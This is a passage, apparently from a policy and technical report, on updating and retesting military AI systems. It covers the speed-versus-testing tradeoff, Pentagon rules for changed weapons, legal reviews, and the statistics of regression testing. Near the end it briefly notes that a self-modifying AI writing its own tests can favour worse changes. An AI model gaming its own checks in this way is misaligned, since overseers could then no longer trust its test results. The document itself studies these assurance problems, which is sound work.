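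The game was much simpler than a battlefield. Workers saw objects with a few plain features and learned after every round whether they had been right. Soldiers often never find out whether an alert was correct, so they would take longer to notice that the system was making different errors. However, soldiers train with a system for months, and an army can warn them that an update is coming.

In a later experiment, *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), the same group found that people work better with an adviser whose errors follow a simple, consistent pattern. An update that makes errors rarer but less consistent could therefore also make an operator's job harder. In *Watch Out For Updates* (2023), Xinru Wang and Ming Yin tested updates that changed a model's explanations for its advice. The new explanations could affect how much people said they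 trusted the model, but not how often they followed its recommendations, so asking operators whether they trust an update is a poor way to find out how they will use it.

Tests of the Patriot provide some evidence from real crews. The PDB-6 software update was meant to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the system's friendly fire in 2003. During an operational test in 2006, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The crews had completed their scheduled training but had not reached the required standard of performance. Army evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required operators to do more than the Army was training them to do.

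This test cannot show whether PDB-6 introduced errors, because badly prepared crews would have struggled with any version. But it shows that a software repair can fail to help if the crews' skills stay the same. Hawley writes that the request to release the update nevertheless mostly left out these problems.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, reported that a later update, PDB-7, performed better than PDB-6.5 against some threats and worse against others. The details are classified, so the size of the decline is not public. A crew with long experience of PDB-6.5 could have been more at risk than a new crew, because some of its firm expectations about the system would have been wrong. Developers who have compared two versions case by case know where the new one does worse and could show operators examples of those cases before the update arrives.

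## Update speed and the rules on retesting

Testing a fix takes time, and until the testers finish, units keep using the version with the known fault. Commanders, testers and politicians disagree about how long that wait should be. Official rules specify who must test a changed system and who may skip the tests. Most of the evidence in this section comes from those rules and from commentary by former officials and outside analysts. It shows what the Pentagon requires and intends, but hardly any of it measures what happened to a system after an update.

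### The case for speed

A fix can go out of date while engineers test it. Suppose an enemy changes its decoys every eight weeks, and retraining a drone's model to recognise the latest ones takes a day. If testing takes four weeks, the new model is useful for about half the time the decoys are in use. If it takes ten, the enemy will have replaced those decoys before the model is deployed.

People who run tests accept this argument too. Schmidt and Guertin have both headed DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), they count rapid reprogramming among the main strengths of modern forces and note that the US Navy updated a warship's Aegis combat software at sea in 2024. Officials in charge of fielding are blunter. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone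 pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

Installing repairs is even more urgent for security flaws, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw is. Microsoft released a repair for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw against computers without the repair and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A military network that waits months for each repair runs the same risk against more capable attackers.

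The most obvious reason to release a fix quickly is that a known fault keeps doing harm until it is corrected. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after a Scud missile killed 28 soldiers there. If the Army had skipped some testing and sent it two days earlier, even a fairly unreliable fix might have been worth having.

### The case for slower release

Schmidt and Guertin argue that every change needs a check that nothing else broke, and that the Pentagon can now field software much faster than it can run such checks. They worry most about connections between systems. A drone update may pass all its own tests and still send a ship or a missile battery data that the receiving software misreads. Joint exercises would expose this, but they are expensive, and the services often cut them to save money or time. Simulation can't yet replace these exercises. The F-35's combat simulator,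 which they consider exemplary, became operational only after the factory had built more than 1,000 aircraft.

Frequent updates also create more opportunities to introduce errors. If each update has a 10 percent chance of introducing a serious regression, the chance of at least one in a year is 19 percent with two updates and 72 percent with twelve.

Software engineers argue, with good reason, that frequent updates are smaller and that small changes are easier to check and undo. Kessel Run's repairs during the Kabul airlift support this argument. But it is weaker for retraining, because Xie and colleagues found that retraining can turn right answers wrong even when the data stay the same. An update that adds a few pictures can therefore change many answers if engineers train the model from scratch.

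Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that haste can also defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then bypass it. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but he and Kane welcome the removal of many old barriers and do not argue for delay in general. They distinguish two kinds of check that people often lump together.

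Security accreditation determines whether a program would endanger the network it runs on. It can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Capability evaluation tests whether the model does its job and how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up accreditation by granting provisional approval, but would not relax capability evaluation. This distinction resolves part of the disagreement, because if most of the delay comes from accreditation, the Pentagon can update models much faster without testing their accuracy any less.

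### When a partly tested fix is the better choice

Suppose a drone overlooks vehicles under camouflage nets, and a unit loses two of its own vehicles a week as a result. Engineers have a fix that should prevent 80 percent of these losses. They have tested it for a day, and full testing would take four more weeks. They estimate a 20 percent chance that the fix contains a serious regression. If it does, the unit will lose five more vehicles a week for two weeks, until it notices the problem and returns to the old version. Full testing would catch the regression.

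If the unit waits, it loses 2 × 4 = 8 vehicles. If it installs the fix and the fix is sound, it loses 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If the fix has the regression, it loses 5.4 a week for two weeks and then 2 a week for two weeks, which makes 14.8. The expected loss from installing it now is

0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 14.8 ≈ 4.2 vehicles.

The partly tested fix is clearly better here. The general rule is to install it if the chance of a serious regression is below

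(W − G) ÷ (B − G),

where W is the loss from waiting, G the loss if the fix is good and B the loss if it is bad. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Expected loss if the unit waits | Expected loss if it installs the fix now | Install if the chance of a regression is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8.0 | 4.2 | 48% |
| The unit doesn't notice the regression for four weeks | 8.0 | 5.6 | 32% |
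| The regression costs 20 vehicles a week, not five | 8.0 | 10.2 | 15% |
| A workaround already cuts losses to 0.5 a week | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4% |

Whether crews have a workaround matters most in deciding how quickly to release a fix. If they can already avoid most of the harm, a hasty fix offers little benefit but can still do as much damage. At Dhahran, restarting the battery every few hours would have given the engineers time to test. No such workaround exists for a new type of jamming that brings down every drone, so even a doubtful fix is worth trying.

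Estimating the chance of a regression is the hard part. The assumed 20 percent lies within Yin and colleagues' range for incorrect operating-system repairs, but that range also counts repairs that only failed to fix the original bug. A retrained model will almost certainly make at least a few new errors, so engineers need to estimate the chance that those errors are dangerous, and they may badly misjudge it after one day of testing.

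The comparison also gives all losses equal weight. A known fault may cause the unit to lose its own vehicles, while the regression may cause it to fire on a bus. A commander can reasonably refuse to trade the first risk for the second, even if the expected total loss is lower.

### The 30-day target

The Pentagon's leaders have prioritized speed. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange deliveries with suppliers in a way that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department is to make the ability to meet that pace a primary criterion when it buys models. The strategy describes military AI as a race and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of a model that does not quite do what its users intend.

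As worded, this target covers what suppliers and the AI office must make possible. It doesn't order every unit to change models each month or require anyone to skip a test. The strategy also contains no procedure for comparing the new model with the old one. It requires monthly reports on deployment speed, and measures of how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but no count of what each update breaks.

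Thirty days would be long enough to learn of some faults from the public. Users noticed within three days that GPT-4o had become flattering after its April 2025 update. But thirty days would have been too short for the faults that began to affect Claude in early August 2025, because Anthropic was still withdrawing faulty changes in mid-September. The public also does not test models on intelligence reports or target lists.

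The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those set by Pentagon policy rather than by law. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. Many rules about retesting are policy, so the board could apparently waive them. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed were long overdue for removal, but they do not list the board's waivers.

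In June, a presidential order added to the pressure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". The one-month deployment deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to the memorandum appears in the January strategy, not in the memorandum's public text. The memorandum also requires testing and orders officials to draw up standard methods for it within 120 days. Kane and Chaudhry object that it provides no money for this and makes no particular office responsible for assurance.

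One clause should reduce surprise changes by requiring the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under such a contract, a supplier could not quietly change a model's standing instructions overnight, as xAI did with Grok on X in July 2025. But an urgent repair could also have to wait for approval.

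### What has happened since January

The Pentagon has published no figures on how often it meets the 30-day target. In a mid-2026 survey cited by Kane and Chaudhry, no Pentagon decision-maker reported a security authorisation that took less than six months. A new model may avoid that wait if it runs on an already approved platform, but a system that needs its own authorisation cannot come close to 30 days. On its website, CDAO presents Swarm Forge, one of the department's priority AI projects, as a success. It says the project took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days, but gives no test results.

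In November the Pentagon issued a corrected copy of a recent memo meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

The largest change to the models themselves followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on the use of Claude for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 1 May it raised the number of suppliers whose models may run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

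It is less clear whether one supplier's model has replaced another's. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said in the court declaration that Grok also supported strikes in that operation through Maven. Neither account explains whether Grok replaced Claude or US forces used both.

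If the Pentagon made such a replacement, it would be a far larger change than an ordinary update, because a model built from different data and by different methods may make quite different errors. Engineers would have to adjust their prompts again, and analysts would have to adjust their habits. The January strategy makes swaps technically easier by requiring systems whose parts other companies can replace, but it doesn't make the results easier to predict.

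### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as still pending in late July. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the requirements below come from the January 2023 version.

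The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system.

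After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states, such as a new mode for searching or firing. DOT&E can order extra tests of each new state. If the change alters how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

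These provisions suit ordinary code better than retraining. A retrained drone may search, track and attack in the same sequence as before, with every safety lock intact, but mistake buses for armoured vehicles. Because it has no new operating state, these provisions would not trigger further tests. A broader provision does cover this case. It requires the service that owns the weapon to monitor whether changes call for more testing to be confident that the weapon will still avoid unintended attacks. But the directive leaves that judgment to the service, and sets no limit on how many cases a new model may get wrong that the old one got right.

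Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from a slightly different group of three before fielding. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval. The table applies the rules to five changes.

| Change | Testing under the directive | New senior review |
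|---|---|---|
| Retraining an autonomous attack drone on more pictures of the same targets | Yes | Only if the new version falls outside the earlier approval |
| Adding a new kind of target to that drone | Yes | Yes, if the earlier approval doesn't cover it |
| Letting a semi-autonomous attack drone choose its own targets | Yes | Yes |
| Updating an operator-supervised system that defends a base against missiles | Yes | No, while it keeps to that use |
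| Replacing the language model in a headquarters | None | No |

The third change may need very little new software. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator has to approve each attack. An update that let the drones attack unless the operator objected would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The directive addresses this by forbidding commanders to modify weapons in ways that avoid the senior review.

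The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but that waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. However, the directive is policy, not law, so the Barrier Removal Board's power might extend to that section.

The last row of the table shows what is probably the directive's biggest gap. A language model that ranks 1,000 targets a day has more influence over who dies than many weapons do, but the directive doesn't apply to it unless it is part of a weapon system. The directive might also not cover an unarmed drone that passes alerts to an artillery crew. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring such software under the testing rules, but every update to a map program or database could then count as a change to a weapon.

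### When a new model passes as a software update

Systems outside the directive must still follow the rules for buying and maintaining software. In a June 2026 study of those rules, Lugo and Davis warned of "procedural flattening", in which a program office treats a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skips the checks that a model needs.

They traced the problem to missing triggers. The rules require a plan for supporting the software throughout its life, including new versions, but they do not clearly establish what loss of performance should lead to retraining or which changes are large enough to need new approval. This hardly matters for the ordinary flight-planning program in their comparison, because its logic stays the same until a programmer rewrites it. Each program office would have to invent its own triggers for the hypothetical targeting AI or accept the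 contractor's.

The guidance on initial testing was better. Lugo and Davis rated it explicit, provided the office also consults separate advice from the Pentagon's AI specialists. An office that overlooks this advice may test a model as if it were conventional software. Lugo and Davis recommend writing the triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and new approval into the support plan that every such program must already produce. This seems easy to do, since it adds a few pages to an existing document, but it would not supply the people to run the tests.

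The clearest federal rules on updates are in memorandum M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. According to Lugo and Davis, it supports contracts that provide for continued testing, independent evaluation and a return to the earlier version. It recommends that agencies keep their own test data and allows them to set a standard that each new version must meet before they use it. These are sensible terms for any military model.

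But M-25-22 does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence systems and military command systems. It could apply to buying an office assistant, but not to buying the targeting AI in Lugo and Davis's example. They still counted M-25-22 in the targeting AI's favour, so the binding rules for such a system are probably weaker than their grades suggest. The June presidential memorandum ordered a separate policy for national security systems, also within 90 days.

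Offices that learn from a bad update may not pass the lesson on. GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Department of Defense, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

### Fewer people to check

All these rules depend on staff who can decide what needs testing and judge the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff roughly in half, saying that much of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the office has since removed nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Directive 3000.09 makes this office responsible for ordering extra tests after a change, so the cuts weaken the rule even though its wording is the same.

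Schmidt and Guertin, who as former heads of the office might be expected to defend it, also criticise the cuts. They write that automated testing may eventually let a small staff do more, but that the tools are still immature and the Pentagon has cut experienced testers before it has anything to replace them with.

A second office, under CDAO, oversees the responsible use of AI. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. That is 126 uses for each person in the office, and it would be about 38 if every post were full. These ratios overstate the problem because the office does not test each system itself, but three people cannot follow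 the updates to 378 systems even by reviewing documents. GAO recommended that CDAO address the shortage and define who does what in the forum where officials discuss such issues.

Having fewer testers makes it less likely that anyone would notice if updates had become worse, though it does not prove that they have. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, are from 2024, when it correctly identified 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

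### Does an update need a new legal review?

Before adopting a weapon, many states have lawyers check whether its use would break international law. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this for any new weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of the weapons it covers, but it does not define how large a modification must be to require a review.

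In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of new weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed review. This rule is easy to apply to a new warhead, but harder to apply to a model that engineers retrain every month or a threshold that a technician moves from 0.6 to 0.5.

Lawyers who favour a narrow reading can point to the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself, for example because nobody can aim it at a military target, and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. In a 2013 article, Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, accused critics of autonomous weapons of confusing the two. On this reasoning, a somewhat less accurate model rarely makes a weapon unlawful in itself. Commanders must consider the weapon's accuracy each time they use it, and a new review is necessary only if the update changes the weapon's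 function or intended use.

The argument for a broad reading is that the model does the aiming in a weapon that picks its own targets. The first review relied on tests of one version, and those tests may reveal little about the next. If the new version can no longer tell a bus from an armoured vehicle, the lawyers' conclusion has lost its basis, even though the weapon looks the same and has the same purpose. Klaudia Klonowska has gone further, arguing that states should also review decision-support systems, which would cover the headquarters language model that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

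The broad reading fits autonomous weapons better, but lawyers could not fully review every retrained model if updates came monthly. They could instead approve limits in advance, such as the permitted kinds of target, the places of use and the highest acceptable error rate for civilian vehicles. A new version would need another review only if tests showed it exceeded those limits. The directive's senior review already works somewhat like this, because it depends on whether a modified weapon falls outside the earlier approval. This method requires reliable test results for every version, so a shortage of testers becomes a legal problem too.

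### Britain's approach

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so the treaty requires it to conduct legal reviews. Its rules on military AI are also broader than the American directive. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, so it applies to a language model in a British headquarters.

The British armed forces rely heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The responsible team must keep it up to date throughout the system's life, which in principle works well for retraining. If a drone's safety case relies on the old model's low error rate for buses, that evidence no longer supports the case once a new model is installed, and the team must either test the new model on buses or explain why the old result still applies.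 The team must show that the whole argument still holds after a change, whereas the American directive requires a check of whether the change has damaged critical safety features.

The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. Engineers had fitted the refuelling equipment in a hurry during the Falklands War of 1982, and the RAF later made it permanent. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the fire, but the people who wrote it had missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that they had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long.

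## Testing a fix before release

Testing can reveal an error that a fix has introduced, but even if the new version passes every trial, engineers cannot rule out new errors. They can only calculate an upper limit on how often the software might fail. More trials lower that limit, and engineers learn more from each trial if they also run the old version on the same case. This evidence comes from mathematics and from civilian experiments on language models and simulated robots. The mathematics also applies to weapons, provided the test cases resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

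### What a clean test rules out

Suppose engineers retrain the drone's model and show it n buses, and it never marks one as an armoured vehicle. If the model makes that mistake with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

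For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and 300 such trials rule out only a rate of 1 in 100. A model that misidentifies one bus in 1,000 would make no errors in a test on 300 buses 74 percent of the time. The invented test on 1,000 vehicles included only 20 buses. Even if the new model had got all 20 right, its error rate on buses could have been as high as 14 percent.

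A single failure makes the test much longer. With one error in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and engineers need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. If they retrain the model to remove the error, they have a new version and must start counting again.

Trials are also rarely independent. Suppose the 3,000 pictures show 100 buses in 30 frames each. If errors on frames of the same bus have a correlation of 0.5, the pictures are worth only about

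3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194

independent trials, and the upper bound is about 1.5 percent instead of 0.1. Nor do 3,000 buses filmed at noon reveal much about how the model does at dusk.

### Evidence from the old version

Running 3,000 clean trials is expensive, so engineers may want to count the old version's good record towards the new one. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. But they agree that engineers cannot treat the old version's trials as trials of the new one. The old record counts for more when similar fixes have rarely made similar systems worse.

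Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much confidence in a new system an assessor can draw from beliefs about the old one. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as 11 percent, because those beliefs leave up to an 11 percent chance that it fails every time. Ten tests without a failure reduce this worst-case figure to 0.5 percent, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1 percent. Further successful tests don't lower it, because the assessor never claimed that the old system failed less often than once in 1,000 uses.

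An assessor should not simply update the old system's reliability estimate with the new test results, even when certain that the fix helped. Clean tests mainly rule out very unreliable systems. If the fix turned a very unreliable system into a mediocre one, the new system is more likely than the old one to pass by luck, so passing is weaker evidence of reliability. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the worst-case failure rate after 10,000 clean tests is 138 in a million, while updating the old estimate would give about 83 in a million.

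The table applies this reasoning to the drone.

| Evidence from before the fix | Use after the fix |
|---|---|
| Saved footage with correct labels | Still valid, unless the right answers have changed |
| The old model's answers on that footage | A baseline for comparison |
| Tests of code that nobody altered | Still valid if nothing the code depends on has changed |
| The old model's error rate | Engineers must measure it again |
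| Trials with crews | Valid only if the new model's errors follow the same pattern |

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) proposes a formal way to sort the evidence in a safety case like this. Murphy et al. assume that evidence for claims unrelated to the system's design remains valid after a change. For other claims, engineers need to either show by analysis that the existing evidence still holds or gather new evidence, which may be easy to get or may require physical trials.

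Test results for a language model can become invalid after any change to its configuration. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that they can also become invalid after a change in how people use the model or how testers score its answers. Testers should therefore write down which changes would invalidate their findings.

### Running both versions on the same cases

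In the earlier example of 10,000 images, retraining raised accuracy from 90 to 92 percent by fixing 500 cases and breaking 300. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether such a gain could be luck. It ignores the 9,200 images on which both models were right or both were wrong. If the two models were equally good, each of the other 800 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. Engineers would expect about 400 fixes, with a standard deviation of 14, so 500 is seven standard deviations too many. The test statistic is

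(fixed − broken)² ÷ (fixed + broken) = 200² ÷ 800 = 50.

If the fix made no difference, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time and would almost never exceed 50. The improvement is real, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

The engineers would have needed about twice as many images per model for the same precision if they had tested each model on a different set. Some images are hard for any model, and comparing the models image by image cancels out the effect of which images happen to be in the test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving with real language models. Across 40 comparisons, the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired method.

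Testing both versions on the same cases does not make a very small test reliable. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates McNemar's test with 20 cases, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. If the method broke two cases instead of one, the figure would be 11 percent. Even with 500 images, if a retrained model changes 8 percent of the results, the test reliably detects only changes in accuracy of about 3.5 points or more. A unit that finds "no significant difference" on 500 images may still have a model that is two or three points less accurate than the old one.

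Some results change even when nobody has changed the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model twice with the same command, and 1.3 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the model to different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8 percent. The cause was rounding, which can differ with the order of the calculations. Engineers should therefore also run the old version twice, to learn how many of the changed answers are due to the fix.

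Kübler and colleagues also compared models with compressed copies, which store numbers less precisely to save memory and time. A military developer might compress a model to fit it on a drone. Their paired test detected accuracy losses as small as 0.3 points over some 20,000 questions. Two compressed copies of one model changed nearly the same share of results, 8.7 and 9.0 percent, but only the second was significantly less accurate. Kübler and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a change by whether it breaks more answers than it corrects, not by how many results change. That makes sense for an office assistant, where one wrong answer does about as much harm as another, but not for a weapon, where some errors do much more harm than others.

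### How few severe errors it takes

McNemar's test counts every broken case equally. Suppose that all 500 corrected errors were minor, such as a tractor labelled as a lorry, but that some of the 300 new ones are severe, such as a bus marked as an armoured vehicle. If a severe error does w times as much harm as a minor one, the update does more harm than good once the number of severe errors exceeds

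200 ÷ (w − 1).

| Harm of a severe error compared with a minor one | Severe errors, out of 300, that make the update harmful |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 23 |
| 50 times | 5 |
| 100 times | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 1 |

The test statistic is 50 in every row. Running McNemar's test on the severe errors alone would not help much either, because with three new severe errors and none corrected, a split that uneven would occur by chance a quarter of the time. But the new model does get the three buses wrong, so someone has to look at the broken cases. At two minutes each, all 300 would take ten hours, which is much less work than collecting and labelling 10,000 images.

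### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a collection of regression tests. The drone's suite might have four parts.

| Part | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen cases | Several thousand ordinary vehicles in the proportions crews meet | Compare every version on the same footage |
| Past failures | Tractors the model once marked as armoured vehicles, and similar scenes | Check that old faults have not returned |
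| Rare but costly situations | Hundreds of buses, ambulances and friendly vehicles | Limit the errors that do the most harm |
| Hidden cases | Recent footage that developers never see | Check that the other results are not a product of tuning |

The share of each type of object in the third part should depend on how much harm an error on it would do, not on how often crews meet it. To rule out an error rate of 1 percent on buses, the army needs to test the software on about 300 different buses and find no errors, even if crews see only one bus a month. The army may have to film the buses in its own country.

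*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends that developers rerun a fixed set of language model tests after changing the model or prompt, or after a major update to the documents the model searches. An answer can pass with different wording if it still meets set conditions, such as including a required fact or refusing a forbidden request. When testers who attack the system find a new weakness, developers add a test for it to the set.

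Rerunning a single recorded failure is a weak test, because developers can fix that case without fixing its cause. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a study of self-driving software, turns one failure into a set of controlled variations with the same cause. After an update, engineers rerun the set to see whether the fault is gone, weaker or still present. The method also checks why each variation fails, to exclude unrelated crashes. For the Patriot, engineers could vary the speed and angle of the Tornado's descent and check when the computer still misidentifies it as an anti-radiation missile. These tests cover only a known fault, so the army still has to search for new ones.

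A test suite becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers add the failed cases to the training data, the model may recognise those pictures without having learnt anything general. Even if nobody trains on the suite, repeated testing can let a faulty model through by chance. A model that mistakes one bus in 100 has a 5 percent chance of passing a test on 300 buses. If developers submit 20 such models, each with errors on different buses, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. They will release the one that passes, but the rule of three no longer applies to it, because they chose it for its clean result.

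Hidden test cases slow overfitting to the tests if somebody other than the developers holds them, limits the number of attempts and reports only whether the model passed. Once developers learn which hidden case the model failed, testers should move it to the set of past failures and replace it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that modify themselves, notes that tests written by such a system can favour changes that do worse under independent evaluation. An army that lets an AI agent write both a repair and its tests should expect the same problem.

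Removing cases to save time can also make a suite too easy. Kübler and colleagues suggest removing those that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times with some added randomness on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping these nearly halved the test, but it also missed 356 of the 2,472 flips that heavy compression caused. The army could reasonably drop such cases for ordinary vehicles, but it should keep every test case that shows a bus.

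### Choosing which tests to rerun

Running the full test suite takes time, especially if it includes flights. For ordinary code, tools can select the tests that depend on the altered lines. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* shows why this fails when a model is retrained. When the researchers applied such a tool to the source code, it selected no tests, because retraining had not changed the code. When they applied it to the weight files, it selected every test, because each retraining changes those files completely.

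The researchers looked for a middle option, using simulated robot arms that fit a peg into a hole. Separately trained modules controlled the four stages of reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. The researchers trained each module four times with different random choices, then tried 48 updates that each replaced one module with another version. They ran each combination 100 times from the same starting positions. By their strict definition, 24 of the updates were regressions.

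| Rule for accepting an update | Full tests needed | Regressions missed, out of 24 | Sound updates rejected, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only the new module | None | 11 | 1 |
| Test the whole robot if the two modules' scores differ by less than ten points | 24 of 48 | 9 | 0 |
| Always test the whole robot | 48 of 48 | 12 | 0 |

Full testing missed the most regressions because the rule accepted any drop of less than five points, and half of the regressions were that small or were ties. With 100 runs per combination, the mixed rule agreed with the correct verdict on 81 percent of updates, against 75 percent for full testing. It required half as much testing, but the difference in agreement could be chance. Full testing had looked clearly best with only 30 runs per combination, at 85 percent against 75 percent for the mixed rule, because 30 runs were too few to detect the small drops.

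Every rule missed more than a third of the regressions, far too many for a weapon, and the experiment covered one main task in simulation. Still, the results suggest that a module's place in the sequence matters. In a second task, opening a door, a good grasping module raised one robot's success rate from 0 to 83 percent, while a good module for the final stage made no difference because the robot had already failed by then. A change to the part of the drone's software that finds vehicles therefore deserves a fuller test than a change to the part that labels them on the map.

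Testers can also save effort by replaying recordings. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, studied small programs that help a model click on the right part of a computer screen by zooming in first. After replacing the model, they either ran each program again or showed the new model the enlarged views that the old one had chosen. Replay took one request per task instead of two to four. They tested five programs, three Claude models and two changes of model, and made their decisions before using a sealed set of applications.

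Replay, which tests the new model on views the old model selected, worked well when those views contained the target. In the 4 to 18 percent of tasks where they didn't, the new model succeeded at most 9 percent of the time on replay, but 21 to 45 percent of the time when it could select its own views. Saved drone footage has the same weakness if the model steers the camera, because it shows only where the old model pointed the camera.

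Even after full retesting on the known applications, the researchers kept two programs that seemed harmless or slightly useful but lowered accuracy by 5.6 and 10.4 points on the sealed applications. The study could not settle whether replay is a safe substitute for retesting, because no program detectably switched between helpful and harmful when the model changed, and retesting is meant to catch such switches. Most of the old decisions were still right, so a method that changed few of them looked good. All three models also came from one company, and both changes were to a larger model.

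### When the simulator changes too

Armies test in simulators because flights are expensive, but developers update the simulators too. Suppose a drone's old AI model succeeded in 90 percent of simulated missions last year, and the new model succeeds in 93 percent this year, in a new version of the simulator. Running both models in both versions of the simulator might give these invented results.

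| | Old simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 95% |
| New model | 88% | 93% |

The new model is two points worse in either simulator. It looked better only because the new simulator is easier.

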